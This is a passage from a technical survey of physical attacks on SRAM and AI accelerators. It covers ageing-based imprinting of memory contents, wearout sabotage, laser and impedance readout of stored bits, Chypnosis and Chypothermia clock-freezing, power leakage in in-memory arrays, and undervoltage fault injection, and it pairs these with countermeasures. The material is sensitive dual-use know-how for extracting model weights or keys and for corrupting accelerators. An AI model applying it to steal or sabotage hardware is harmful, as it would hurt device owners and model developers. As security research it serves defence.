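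Mahmod and Hicks list 13 vulnerable devices from eight manufacturers. Longer stress improved the results, but with diminishing returns. On the SAML11, accuracy rose from 88.2% after 2 hours of stress to 95.7% after 8 and 96.1% after 16.

All the errors came from cells that had held their preferred value and were too mismatched for ageing to reverse. An attacker with an earlier record of the cells' start-up values could still recover some of these bits. If a cell started as 1 every time before the stress but only 80% of the time afterwards, it must have held a 1. This correction reduced the error rate on the SAML11 from 2.8% to 1.27%.

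Both error rates are low enough to recover a 128-bit key. At 2.8%, about four bits are wrong, and a computer can try the roughly 2²³ possible corrections in seconds. At the lower rate, there are about 2¹³ corrections to try.

Firmware is the same on every device of a given model, so an attacker can combine several copies. If each copy has an independent error rate p, a majority vote among three is wrong with probability

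3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 12.4%, the average for the NXP chips, this gives 4.2%, which matches the measured rate. With records of the earlier state, the error fell to 1.7%.

### Recovery without an earlier record

A thief who buys a used chip rarely has a record of how it behaved when new. In *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this record by ageing the chip further. After reading the imprinted power-on state, they filled the memory with 1s and then with 0s, for two hours each at 100 °C, and repeated the cycle three times. This wore both sides of each cell to about the same level and roughly restored the original mismatch. They then read the power-on state again. Cells whose value changed between the two sets of readings had carried an imprint.

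Tisha and colleagues recovered 21% of an image from one memory segment, 56% from four segments that held the same data and 99% from 32. The segments came from only two stand-alone SRAM chips, but recovery improved about as much as it would if each segment independently revealed a random 21% of the bits. Four segments would then reveal 1 − 0.79⁴, or 61%.

### Pentimento: imprints on a rented chip

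BTI also affects transistors outside memory cells, and on some chips a later customer can measure the effect remotely. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can configure, for running neural networks and other uses. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) studied Amazon's F1 service, which wipes each FPGA before the next customer receives it.

Researchers held random bits on 64 signal routes for 200 hours. They then released the bits, set every route to 0, and measured the signal delays hourly for 25 hours. Routes that had held a 1 recovered noticeably, while those that had held a 0 changed much less. This difference revealed the old values without a measurement from before the victim's session.

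The differences were tiny. In a separate test, the delay of 1,000-picosecond routes changed by at most 0.2 picoseconds on the cloud FPGA and by 1 to 2 picoseconds on a new board. Longer routes gave a stronger signal, but most of the sensitive routes in a security chip design that the team examined had delays of only a few hundred picoseconds.

Drewes and colleagues name neural network weights as a possible target, because some accelerator designs are public and show where the weights are held. They did not recover any weights. An attacker would need to rent the same FPGA soon after the victim. The method applies to weights held on the FPGA's wiring. The team considered imprints in its small SRAM tables too faint for sensors on a cloud chip to detect.

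### Stress on an accelerator's buffers

The SRAM results come from microcontrollers, Raspberry Pi processors and stand-alone memory chips. Accelerators use similar cells, but many overwrite them constantly. Natural imprinting depends on the share of time each cell holds a 1.

Suppose a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights passes through a 50 MB buffer in 140 tiles, each of which stays for 5 microseconds. A full pass takes 0.7 milliseconds, so in six months of constant use each cell goes through the same sequence of 140 bits about 22 billion times. The repetition does not even out the wear, because the same bits return on every pass. Hanif and Shafique (2021) show in *DNN-Life* that how evenly a cell wears depends on K, the number of different tiles.

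If 1s and 0s are equally common, the share of 1s that a cell holds over K tiles typically differs from one half by 0.5 ÷ √K, or about 4 percentage points for 140 tiles. One pull-up transistor is then under stress 54% of the time and the other 46%. When one set of weights stays in place, the figures are 100% and 0%.

Babu and colleagues give the effect of part-time stress as roughly α^0.35, where α is the share of time the transistor is on. The table combines this with a shift of 50 millivolts after ten years of constant stress, which the power law reduces to 30 after six months:

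| Use of the buffer | Time each pull-up transistor is under stress | Difference in threshold shift after six months |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of weights | 100% and 0% | 30 millivolts |
| 20 tiles in rotation | 61% and 39% | 4 millivolts |
| 140 tiles in rotation | 54% and 46% | 1 millivolt |

These are estimates for a modern process under heavy stress, and the older chips in the experiments aged more slowly at normal voltage. The fixed weights leave an imprint more than 20 times as strong as the 140 tiles do, and this ratio is more reliable than the absolute values. Even a perfect measurement of the rotating buffer would show only whether a cell had held more 1s than 0s, not which weights it had held.

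Some cells in a rotating buffer still age unevenly. For example, a cell that always holds the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight nearly always holds a 0, so its imprint is strong but reveals only the number format. Activations change with every input, so individual inputs should leave even less trace than weights.

### Which accelerators are exposed

Small edge accelerators that keep a whole model in SRAM are the clearest candidates for natural imprinting. The Edge TPU does this with models that fit in its 8 MB. In-memory computing designs, where the memory array multiplies inputs by stored weights, also tend to keep weights in place. Very large chips could do the same. Hanif and Shafique mention wafer-sized processors with 18 GB of on-chip memory, enough for 18 billion 8-bit weights.

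An attacker who can raise the voltage would be able to imprint a tile without months of fixed weights, by freezing the accelerator while that tile is in the buffer. As with Volt Boot, the attacker would get a single snapshot, which could contain all of a small model but less than 1% of the large model above. Each further tile could take days of stress. An encryption key that is always stored in the same place would be a more practical target.

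The attacker would also have to access the SRAM's power supply, keep the chip working at high voltage, and read the power-on state before start-up code overwrites it. Mahmod and Hicks expect their method to work on desktop and server processors, but they did not test any.

A model stolen this way would contain more errors than one stolen with DeepFreeze, which damaged 0.04% of the weights. At the SAML11's error rate of 2.8% per bit, about one in five 8-bit weights would be wrong. A majority vote on each bit across three devices with the same model would reduce this to about one in 55, if the errors were independent. With a single device, the thief would probably have to repair the model by retraining it.

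### Countermeasures and their costs

Periodic inversion balances the wear by storing each bit as its opposite half the time. An accelerator could read, invert and rewrite 8 MB in about a quarter of a millisecond at 64 bytes per clock cycle and 1 gigahertz. Doing this every hour would have almost no effect on performance. The circuitry has to record which data it has inverted so that it can restore the weights before using them.

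Simple inversion can fail in a buffer with rotating tiles. If the accelerator inverts every second write and each pass has an even number of writes, it inverts the same tiles every time. Hanif and Shafique simulated a small digit classifier on a TPU-like accelerator, and almost all the memory cells still aged badly with this method. Inverting tiles at random instead balanced the wear in all their tests. For a 64-bit connection, random inversion needed 295 units of circuit area, compared with 195 for simple inversion, and used 28% more power. They designed random inversion to extend the memory's life, but balancing the wear also weakens the imprint.

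The numbers of inverted and uninverted writes have to be close to equal. When McMahan and colleagues inverted one write in five, the chip still leaked slightly more than they expected from chance. Inversion also does not stop the UnTrustZone attack, because the raised voltage it uses freezes the processor before it can invert anything.

Moving the data spreads the wear over more cells. Drewes and colleagues suggest moving secrets around an FPGA or switching to another one, but moving a running program takes extra work, and partial imprints may remain in several places. A customer could also keep the FPGA for a while after deleting the design, or the provider could hold it back for days or weeks, but either way someone pays for an idle chip. On the new board, routes that had held a 1 recovered in 30 to 50 hours when set to the opposite value, whereas those that had held a 0 took more than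 200 hours.

Overwriting SRAM at start-up hides the power-on state from software, although the imprint remains in the transistors. On the NXP microcontroller, clearing 320 KB would take 640 microseconds, which Mahmod and Hicks consider a significant delay for some embedded devices. Signed start-up software and a locked debugging port can also keep an attacker from reading the imprint.

Ageing sensors measure how much a chip's circuits have slowed down. They use area and power, and usually monitor only the slowest paths. To stop the UnTrustZone attack, a sensor would have to trigger an erasure early, while the processor was frozen. A voltage detector is a more direct defence. One Nuvoton microcontroller resets its SRAM when the core voltage exceeds 2.3 volts, but its normal voltage is about 1.2 volts, so an attacker can still stay below that threshold and apply a weaker stress for longer.

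Before disposal, an owner could remove most of the imprint with Tisha and colleagues' method of writing alternating 1s and 0s, which takes 12 hours in a heated chamber. Stephen Vellankanni removed nearly all of the imprint on most chips with a dose of radiation, but this requires specialist equipment.

### Wearing out a chip to cause errors

Attackers can also use ageing for sabotage. Transistors slow down as they age, so a signal may miss the clock edge at which the next circuit reads it and produce a wrong bit. Manufacturers leave a timing margin for normal wear, but an attacker can try to use it up early.

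*Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary program that repeats instructions chosen to stress one path in a processor's floating-point unit. In simulation, the path aged 7.1 times as fast as under normal programs, so a margin meant to last five years would run out in about eight months. Other programs on the same processor would then receive wrong results. The paper suggests that malicious software could wear out a vehicle's neural network processor in the same way, but it does not model such a processor.

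*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) simulates an attack in which a malicious supplier swaps the input wires of selected adders in an accelerator during manufacturing. The swap doesn't change the sums, but it keeps certain transistors under stress for longer. After four years in the simulation, image classifiers had lost 51% of their accuracy on average, and transformers 14%. The swap adds almost no circuitry, and the chip passes its initial tests because the errors appear only with age.

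Both attacks wear out arithmetic circuits, but a program could also weaken SRAM cells by keeping the same data in a buffer for years. Hanif and Shafique estimate that a cell loses 10.8% of its noise margin in seven years if it holds 1s and 0s equally often, and 26.1% if it always holds the same bit. If Drapatz's read margin of 243 millivolts shrank by those percentages, it would fall to 217 millivolts in the first case and 180 in the second. The cell would still work at its normal voltage, but if the supply dropped, it would fail at a higher voltage than a new cell.

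## Reading SRAM cells through lasers, impedance and supply current

An attacker with laboratory equipment can read an SRAM cell while it holds its bit, without restarting the chip or running software on it. Different transistors are on when a cell holds 0 than when it holds 1, which changes how the cell reflects light, responds to heat and loads the power supply. A static side channel is a measurement that reveals stored bits this way while the chip's clock is stopped.

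### Which transistors conduct

In each of the cell's two inverters, exactly one transistor conducts at a time. If the pull-up transistors are drawn above the pull-down transistors, the top right and bottom left transistors conduct for one bit value, and the top left and bottom right for the other. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) points out that a single image of the conducting transistors therefore reveals every bit in view.

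The total leakage current is a weaker clue to the stored bit, because a cell whose mirror-image halves matched perfectly would draw the same current for a 0 as for a 1. Real cells draw slightly different currents in the two states because their transistors never match exactly.

### Laser logic state imaging

Silicon is largely transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1 micrometre. An attacker can expose the back of the chip, where no metal wiring blocks the light, and scan a laser across the transistors. The electric field in a transistor slightly alters the light the transistor reflects.

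A cell that holds its bit gives a steady reflection, which is hard to separate from the background. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. The field in the conducting transistors rises and falls with the ripple, while the field in the others barely changes. A filter tuned to the ripple's frequency produces an image in which the conducting transistors are bright.

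The main limit is resolution. The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is roughly

0.61 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2026), whose attack on FPGAs, *Chypnosis*, used this technique, had a 1.3-micrometre light source and a lens with an aperture of 0.76, which gives about 1 micrometre. A dense SRAM cell in a 28-nanometre process covers only about 0.13 square micrometres, so a spot of that width takes in around six cells. Scaled up to a 180-nanometre process, the same cell would cover about 5 square micrometres and be easy to tell from its neighbours. Lenses that touch the silicon can resolve finer detail.

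### Thermal laser stimulation

Thermal laser stimulation uses a similar microscope but measures the supply current instead of the reflected light. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) explain the effect in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*:

1. The laser warms one end of a conducting transistor. The temperature difference creates a small voltage, known as the Seebeck voltage.
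2. The cell's internal wiring carries this voltage to the gate of a transistor that is switched off in the opposite inverter.
3. That transistor opens very slightly, and the cell draws more current. Leakage depends exponentially on gate voltage, so even a tiny voltage has a measurable effect.

The attacker records the current for each laser position. Two of four spots in each cell appear bright, and if the bit is reversed, the other two appear bright instead. Lasers can flip bits by freeing charge in the silicon, but this laser's wavelength is too long to do that, so the scan leaves the data intact.

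*Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) tested the method on the SRAM of an MSP430 microcontroller. The researchers filled the memory with 0s, put the chip into a low-power mode and scanned it in steps of half a micrometre. Most of the image showed a regular pattern, but some strips were irregular because they held data that the program had written while entering low-power mode. Closer scans distinguished single bits, and the researchers concluded that they could read the whole memory once they had worked out its layout. Krachenfels and colleagues estimated that such a set-up costs about $100,000.

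### Reading a chip without knowing its layout

An image of bright spots is of little use unless the attacker knows which cell holds which bit. To solve this, Krachenfels and colleagues loaded random keys into a second chip of the same model, took an image for each key, and trained neural networks to predict every key bit from the image. The networks then predicted unknown keys on other chips with high accuracy.

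Researchers attacked the SRAM of a 180-nanometre microcontroller, the dedicated key memory of a 20-nanometre FPGA and the registers of a 60-nanometre FPGA. According to *Trojan Awakener* (2021), the microcontroller attack used laser logic state imaging.

Only the microcontroller result involves an ordinary SRAM array. Registers consist of flip-flops, which each store one bit and update it on a clock edge. They are larger than SRAM cells and usually further apart. A small key memory may also be less dense than an accelerator's buffer, so the 20-nanometre result does not show that the same equipment could read such a buffer.

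### Impedance and leakage current

Impedance analysis infers stored bits from a chip's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current. It requires no laser or view of the silicon. The stored bits determine which transistors connect the chip's internal wires to the power supply, so they slightly change the impedance of the whole supply network. The attacker uses a vector network analyser, a standard laboratory instrument, to send radio-frequency signals into the supply line and measure the reflections. Impedance varies with frequency, and different parts of the chip respond at different frequencies, which helps the attacker tell bits apart.

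An earlier version of *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) used this method on an encryption circuit in an FPGA. The circuit masked its key by splitting each bit into three random-looking shares. A key bit of 1 might be stored as 0, 1 and 0, whose exclusive-or is 1. Masking defeats many power measurements because no single share reveals anything about the key, but a static measurement can capture all three shares at once.

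The researchers first took 20,000 measurements with known random values to learn how each of the 24 share bits for one key byte affected the signal. They then froze the circuit with an unknown value inside and averaged 400 measurements of that state. With enough averaging, they recovered all 24 bits, which were stored in flip-flops.

Static power analysis is in principle the simplest of the four methods, because the attacker only measures the leakage current of the stopped chip. But that measurement includes the leakage of every cell on the supply line. In a one-megabit array, even if flipping one bit doubled that cell's leakage, the total would change by only about one part in a million. A higher supply voltage strengthens the signal, so the method works best on a chip running above its normal voltage.

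| Method | What the attacker measures | Finest detail shown | Memory read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser logic state imaging | Reflected laser light | Single cells and flip-flops | SRAM at 180 nm, FPGA registers at 60 and 28 nm |
| Thermal laser stimulation | Supply current while a laser heats one spot | Single cells | SRAM in an MSP430, key memory at 20 nm |
| Impedance analysis | Radio signals returned by the supply network | Single bits, after training on known data | FPGA flip-flops at 28 nm |
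| Static power analysis | Total leakage current | The sum over a supply line | Registers in encryption circuits |

### Why the clock has to stop

For the best image quality, Mitard and colleagues kept the laser on each point for 33 milliseconds. Their circuit ran at 10 megahertz, so 330,000 clock cycles would have passed in that time. A complete image of one flip-flop took about 35 minutes, after they narrowed the scan to a small area. If the data had changed during the scan, the image would have mixed many values.

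Stopping the clock is difficult on secure chips. Many generate their own clock internally, so an attacker cannot simply disconnect it. Some have sensors that erase secrets if the clock stops or the voltage leaves its normal range.

Data that stays in place on its own is an exception. Krachenfels and colleagues note that some encryption circuits leave their keys in registers after finishing. Weights in a small edge accelerator can also stay in the same cells between runs, so an attacker may only need to leave the device switched on and idle.

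### Chypnosis: freezing the chip with a voltage drop

Mitard and colleagues stopped the clock by lowering the chip's supply voltage. At a low enough voltage, the transistors are too weak to drive the wires and gates that carry the clock signal, so all switching stops. SRAM cells and flip-flops can hold their bits at a lower voltage than this. At voltages between the two limits, the chip hibernates, and it resumes where it left off when the voltage rises again.

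They tested AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7 FPGAs and Microchip's PolarFire SoC, which combines an FPGA with processor cores. All three use 28-nanometre processes. The AMD chips normally run at about 1 volt. The Artix-7 hibernated at 0.64 volts, just above the level of around 0.63 volts at which it crashed, and the Kintex-7 hibernated at 0.555 volts. The PolarFire, which keeps its configuration in flash memory, hibernated anywhere between about 0.9 and 0.2 volts.

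To confirm that the Kintex-7 had stopped, the researchers used a camera that detects the faint light from switching transistors. The camera detected light from a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that switches continuously, at normal voltage but not during hibernation.

The AMD chips provide some evidence about SRAM as well as flip-flops. They store their configuration in SRAM cells throughout the chip and still worked after waking up, so those cells must have kept their contents, although the researchers did not read them with a laser.

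The voltage also had to drop quickly to avoid detection. AMD's built-in sensor digitizes the voltage and compares it with a limit. An ordinary laboratory power supply set off the alarm when it lowered the voltage. A faster source put the chip into hibernation within 80 microseconds, and the sensor's last reading still showed a normal voltage.

Two clock sensors from earlier research failed for another reason. They detected that the clock had stopped, but the circuit that should have overwritten the secret needed one more clock edge, and by then nothing on the chip could switch. The attack also bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, which was running on an FPGA. The researchers then read protected data from the hibernating chip with both laser imaging and impedance analysis. The laser image was noisier than at normal voltage, but 0s and 1s were still distinguishable.

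### How AMD and Microchip responded

In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* (2025), AMD says it believes the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 are affected. As of the December 2025 revision, it was still investigating other products, including its Alveo cards, Kria modules and Versal chips. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists the PolarFire SoC as affected. Microchip considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker could extract the keys protecting the FPGA's configuration during programming, because programming is infrequent and usually happens in a trusted place.

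Both companies recommend the defence that Mitard and colleagues developed, a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset. An asynchronous reset clears the flip-flops without waiting for a clock edge. AMD believes the defence can work but has not confirmed it.

In an accelerator, the defence would leave data in SRAM exposed. Ordinary SRAM cells have no reset line, as flip-flops can, so clearing a buffer normally means writing to it row by row with a running clock. Mitard and colleagues cite an earlier laser attack in which the chip's sensors wiped the flip-flops but not the SRAM. An accelerator would need SRAM that it could erase all at once, or would have to keep the weights in SRAM encrypted until it used them.

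AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, a 2026 notice about a different attack, places physical attacks through the back of the chip outside the threat model for its 7-series FPGAs.

### Chypothermia: disabling clocks and sensors with cold

Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chypothermia* that cooling can also stop a chip's clock and disable its voltage sensors. Both rely on analogue circuits designed for a limited temperature range, while digital circuits tolerate much lower temperatures.

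The team poured liquid nitrogen over three chips:

| Chip | Process | Temperature at which the clock failed |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | 16 nm | −100 °C |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC | 28 nm | −150 °C |
| AMD Spartan-7 | 28 nm | −176 °C |

The Zynq chip's temperature and voltage readings stuck at their last values while the chip kept getting colder. Its internal clock remained stopped even after it warmed up. The PolarFire stopped responding for more than five minutes, and its counters then resumed from their previous values. The Zynq was on AMD's Kria KV260 Vision AI kit, a board sold for running image models, but the experiment did not involve a neural network.

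Liquid nitrogen cools the chip slowly enough for a temperature sensor to raise an alarm first. The team therefore combined milder cooling with the fast voltage drop. Many circuits made in modern processes slow down in the cold, including the delay chain that a clock monitor uses to detect a stopped clock.

They tested this on a version of OpenTitan running on the Spartan-7, with the recommended asynchronous monitor and a temperature alarm set to −40 °C. At room temperature, the monitor detected the voltage drop and erased the encryption key. In a chamber at −36 °C, it missed the drop, and the key survived. They confirmed this by waking the chip and reading the key registers electronically, so they demonstrated the freezing but not a laser readout from the cooled chip.

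The PolarFire's test circuit ran faster as the temperature fell, down to about −125 °C. Dana and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to heat such a chip, rather than cool it, to slow its monitor.

As a defence, the team surrounded the monitor with 1,500 small ring oscillators that switch on in the cold and act as heaters. They warmed the chip from −29 to −22.5 °C, which was enough for the monitor to detect the attack again. The heaters raised the core's power consumption from about 30 to 323 milliwatts while active and used no power at normal temperatures. Sturdier components or a tamper-detecting enclosure would also help, at extra cost. The team informed AMD and Microchip in June 2026, and both acknowledged the report.

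Chypnosis and Chypothermia have been shown only on FPGAs and systems-on-chip. Dana and colleagues expect the same effects in chips with fixed circuits, which use similar clock generators and sensors, but they did not test any.

### From one register to megabytes of weights

The size of a neural network is a serious obstacle to laser imaging. At 35 minutes per bit, a 256-bit key would take about six days to read, while the 64 million bits in 8 MB of weights would take more than 4,000 years. An image of a dense array would capture many cells at once, so that estimate is too pessimistic. But even if ten points per cell were enough, at 33 milliseconds each, the scan would take

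64,000,000 × 10 × 0.033 seconds ≈ 21 million seconds,

or about eight months. The device would have to stay powered and correctly aligned under the microscope throughout.

An attacker could save time by reading only the top bit of each weight, which would take about a month for the 8 million weights in this example. DeepSteal showed that the top bits alone can be enough to train a good substitute for some models. This saves time only if the memory's layout lets the laser skip the other bits.

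The regular arrangement of the cells also helps an attacker, who could load known weights into an identical accelerator and train a neural network to distinguish 0s from 1s in one part of the array. The same network might then work on the rest of the array, although Krachenfels and colleagues trained theirs to predict specific key bits. A few misread bits would usually do little harm to the copied model.

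In laser logic state imaging, cells outside the laser spot add little noise, so a larger memory mainly makes the scan longer. But thermal stimulation relies on detecting one cell's response in the total supply current. At the leakage per cell that Drapatz measured, 8 MB of SRAM would draw about 1.6 milliamperes, and fluctuations in that current could hide the signal.

With the same 8 MB, the effect of one bit in static power analysis would shrink to about one part in 64 million, even under the generous assumption above. Impedance analysis also measures many cells together, and an attacker would have to use its frequency patterns to distinguish millions of bits instead of 24. Both methods are more plausible for reading an encryption key than for reading a whole model.

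### When the memory does the arithmetic

In-memory computing makes the cell currents part of the calculation. The weights stay in a memory array, and the inputs switch on its rows. Each cell contributes current according to its stored weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire:

column current = sum of (input × weight) × current per cell.

In an SRAM-based design, a cell might draw current from a shared wire when its row is on if it stores a 1, but not if it stores a 0. An analogue-to-digital converter turns the total current into a number. This saves energy because the weights don't have to move, but it also makes power consumption depend directly on the weights.

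Suppose an attacker can switch on one row of an array with 128 columns. The supply current then shows how many of the row's 128 cells hold a 1, but not which ones. If the bits are random, this count provides only about 4.5 bits of information. To identify individual cells, the attacker has to separate the columns.

When only one row of an array is on, the power consumption of its analog-to-digital converter may reveal the weights column by column. Several columns often share one converter, which processes them in turn, and the energy for each conversion depends on the result. Lee and colleagues describe an attack in which neural networks predicted all 12 output bits of a commercial converter from its power consumption, each with over 99% accuracy. They measured a real chip, but tested only a converter, not a memory array.

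Lee and colleagues list SRAM-based arrays among the vulnerable designs. They also cite a study that used laser imaging of an in-memory accelerator to infer the model's architecture, which was possible because the regular layout shows which regions are active for each layer. The more detailed supply-current studies below cover resistive and magnetic memory, so they are only indirect evidence about SRAM.

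### Resistive and magnetic arrays

Resistive and magnetic cells store a bit as a high or low resistance, as Tisha and Guin (2025) explain in *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*. The current through a cell therefore depends on the bit it stores. These cells also keep their data when the power is off.

In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated an accelerator with resistive arrays and recorded each array's power consumption over time. Arrays that started together belonged to the same layer. Those that ran longer usually held convolutional layers, which reuse their weights many times on each image. From such clues, the researchers reconstructed the full architecture of LeNet, a small image classifier, but not its individual weights.

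The attacker in this study could control the inputs and measure each array separately, which may require opening the chip. They also knew the size of the arrays and the type of converter. *PowerGAN* (2023), another power attack on resistive arrays, also assumes the attacker knows the hardware design. *SCARE* (2020) uses power and timing measurements to identify the functions that two in-memory designs perform. The attacker compares the target with simulations or test chips whose functions are known.

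In the dissertation *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) recovered fixed weights from simulated resistive and magnetic arrays. One method was correlation analysis, in which the attacker predicts the power consumption for each possible weight and picks the weight whose prediction best matches the measurements. Differences between individual cells contributed to the leakage rather than hiding the weights.

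A large model is less of an obstacle here than in laser imaging, because many arrays work at the same time and one input can test a row in each. Each sum also involves relatively few cells, since Wang and colleagues give 128 by 128 cells as a typical limit for a resistive array. But if the attacker can measure only the whole chip's current, the measurement combines the activity of thousands of arrays. The attacker also directly controls only the first layer's inputs and has to infer what reaches the later layers.

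### Balancing and masking the current

During a read, an ordinary six-transistor SRAM cell draws nearly the same current whether it holds a 0 or a 1, because it always discharges one of its two bitlines. An in-memory design that sums the current on only one bitline loses this balance.

Designers could restore it by storing the opposite of each bit in a second cell and switching both on together. One of the two would always draw current, so the total would no longer depend on the weight. This would double the number of storage cells, so 8 MB of weights would take up 16 MB. Small mismatches would still leak some information, and so would the converters unless designers balanced them too. Balancing the current also wouldn't stop an attacker from reading each cell separately with a laser.

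Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator that masks its computation by splitting each input into two random shares and processing them in separate adders. An attacker who does not know the shares cannot predict the power consumption for a guessed weight. The sign of the result still leaked, so the designers added a circuit that uses equal power for either sign.

In one digital accelerator, a strong form of masking with three shares increased energy consumption 37.9 times. Its designers reduced this to 5.5 times, with 64% more area, by restricting the weights to powers of two and redesigning the arithmetic. The restriction had little effect on accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats. Another defence shuffles the order of the multiplications and the units that perform them. Lee and colleagues report that many of these defences need at least about twice the area and power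 to maintain the same speed.

These figures come from digital accelerators. In an analogue array, masked inputs would require at least one pass for each share, which would cancel some of the energy savings of in-memory computing. Masking the weights instead helps little if the shares stay in the same cells, because an attacker who can measure both sets of shares could recover and combine them. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to keep rewriting the array with fresh shares.

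## Flipping SRAM bits with low voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers

An attacker who can reach a chip's power supply or the surface of its package can change bits in SRAM as well as read them. A low supply voltage makes the weakest cells fail, an electromagnetic pulse disturbs a whole region of the chip, and focused light can flip a single cell. In many experiments it is unclear whether the fault arose in a memory cell or in the surrounding logic. This matters because error correction on a buffer does not correct a faulty multiplication.

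### Four ways to fail at low voltage

Lowering the supply voltage weakens every transistor in an SRAM cell, which can then fail in four ways:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect on the stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| Read disturbance | Current from the bitline pushes the side storing 0 past the switching point | It flips |
| Failed write | The access transistor is too weak to force the cell into its new state | The old bit stays |
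| Slow access | The bitline has not fallen far enough when the sense amplifier decides | None, but the chip reads a wrong value |
| Lost hold | The inverters are too weak to keep both states stable | The cell settles into the state it favours |

*Efficient Test of Dynamic Read Destructive Faults in SRAM Memories* (Dilillo, Girard and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of read disturbance. A read can return the wrong value immediately, or it can return the right value but flip the cell, so that the error appears only at the next read. A slower clock helps when cells take too long to access, but not when an idle cell loses its value. These hold failures are usually the last to appear as the voltage drops, because an idle cell has a much larger noise margin than one being read.

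Error rates climb steeply as the supply voltage drops because each cell has its own lowest working voltage. Suppose these voltages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 volts and a standard deviation of 30 millivolts. In a buffer of 64 million cells, about 18 would fail at 0.65 volts, 2,000 at 0.62 and 86,000 at 0.59. The first cells to fail are in the extreme tail of the curve, and each further drop in voltage reaches a part of the curve that contains many more cells.

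### Error rates in real memory

Much of the published data comes from FPGAs, whose on-chip SRAM blocks, called block RAM, have a separately adjustable supply. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports tests on 28-nanometre FPGAs with a normal block RAM voltage of 1 volt. There were no faults until the voltage fell below a safe minimum. As the voltage dropped further, the number of faults grew exponentially until the FPGA stopped responding. Just before the crash, a VC707 board had 652 faults per megabit, or about 0.06% of its bits. Two KC705 boards had 254 and 60, so even chips of the same type can differ by a factor of four.

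*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) reports the most relevant measurements for accelerators, taken from 32 of the 4 KB SRAM arrays in a 14-nanometre neural network chip. The researchers counted every bit that read back differently from how it was written. This count combines failed reads and failed writes, so it does not show which of the four failures was most common. The error rate again rose exponentially as the voltage fell below the lowest error-free level.

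The weak cells are largely fixed for each chip. *MoRS* (2021), a study of undervolted FPGA memory, found mostly the same number of faults in the same places from run to run, but very different fault locations on two boards of the same model. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that a cell that fails at one voltage is likely to fail at every lower voltage. On one of the chips shown in that paper, the errors ran along columns instead of being scattered at random.

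Faults can also be concentrated in a small part of the memory. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) reports that on a VC707 with 2,030 SRAM blocks, more than 90% of the faults were in 1.8% of the blocks (about 37). A designer can keep weights out of those blocks.

This repeatability helps an attacker who wants to cause the same wrong output every time. If an accelerator always loads a model into the same cells, each drop to the same voltage will corrupt the same weights. But the attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, and has to map them separately on each chip.

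### Saving energy by accepting errors

Designers sometimes lower the SRAM voltage to save energy. A circuit's switching energy is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19%. Memory accesses account for much of an accelerator's energy use, and neural networks tolerate some random errors.

Stutz and colleagues estimate that using a network that tolerates 1% wrong bits could cut SRAM energy by roughly 30%. They trained networks with random bit errors in the weights and also limited the size of the weights, which makes a network rely on more of them. Networks with 8-bit weights saved about 20% of the energy and lost less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on small photographs. The training did not use a map of any particular chip's weak cells. Networks trained on one chip's map did not tolerate errors well on another chip or at a different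 voltage.

*Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a 22-nanometre chip for small battery-powered devices that takes this approach with one-bit weights. Its designers measured how far they could lower the SRAM voltage before accuracy fell by 1%. Because a single wrong bit in an instruction can crash a program, the processor ran its program during the error tests from a separate memory that stayed error-free at every voltage tested.

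### Six transistors or eight

The ordinary six-transistor cell uses the same bitlines for reading and writing, so every read exposes the stored bit to current from outside. An eight-transistor cell adds two transistors and a separate bitline for reading. The stored voltage drives the gate of one added transistor, and the other connects that transistor to the read bitline, so no read current enters the loop of inverters that holds the bit. This removes read disturbance and lets designers size the other six transistors for reliable writing. The cell takes up more space, and it can still lose its bit if the supply voltage falls too far.

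Hybrid memories store the high bits of each number in eight-transistor cells and the low bits in six-transistor cells. If only the lowest five bits of an INT8 weight can fail, the largest possible error is 31 steps, compared with 128 for a flipped sign bit.

Moitra and Panda (2020), in *Exposing the Robustness and Vulnerability of Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM Memory Architectures*, found that even these smaller errors could be used for an attack. In simulations, adding low-voltage errors to chosen parts of a network's weights reduced accuracy by more than 60%, and the network's confidence in its wrong answers was over 90%. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and some control over which parts of the memory receive the errors. On a finished chip, an attacker could change the voltage but not the number of eight-transistor cells. Errors placed in selected layers also made the networks 2 to 8%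 more accurate on adversarial examples, because they interfered with the carefully chosen changes to the image.

### Turning the voltage down as an attack

Stutz and colleagues cite work in which an attacker lowers the voltage. The attacker may not need physical access. *MoRS* describes FPGA boards on which software can adjust the SRAM's supply voltage through a power management bus. An attacker who gained control of that software could lower the voltage into the range where cells fail. At the VC707's error rate, about 40,000 of the 64 million bits in an 8 MB buffer would be wrong. These errors would be random, and INT8 weights withstand random errors much better than floating-point weights do.

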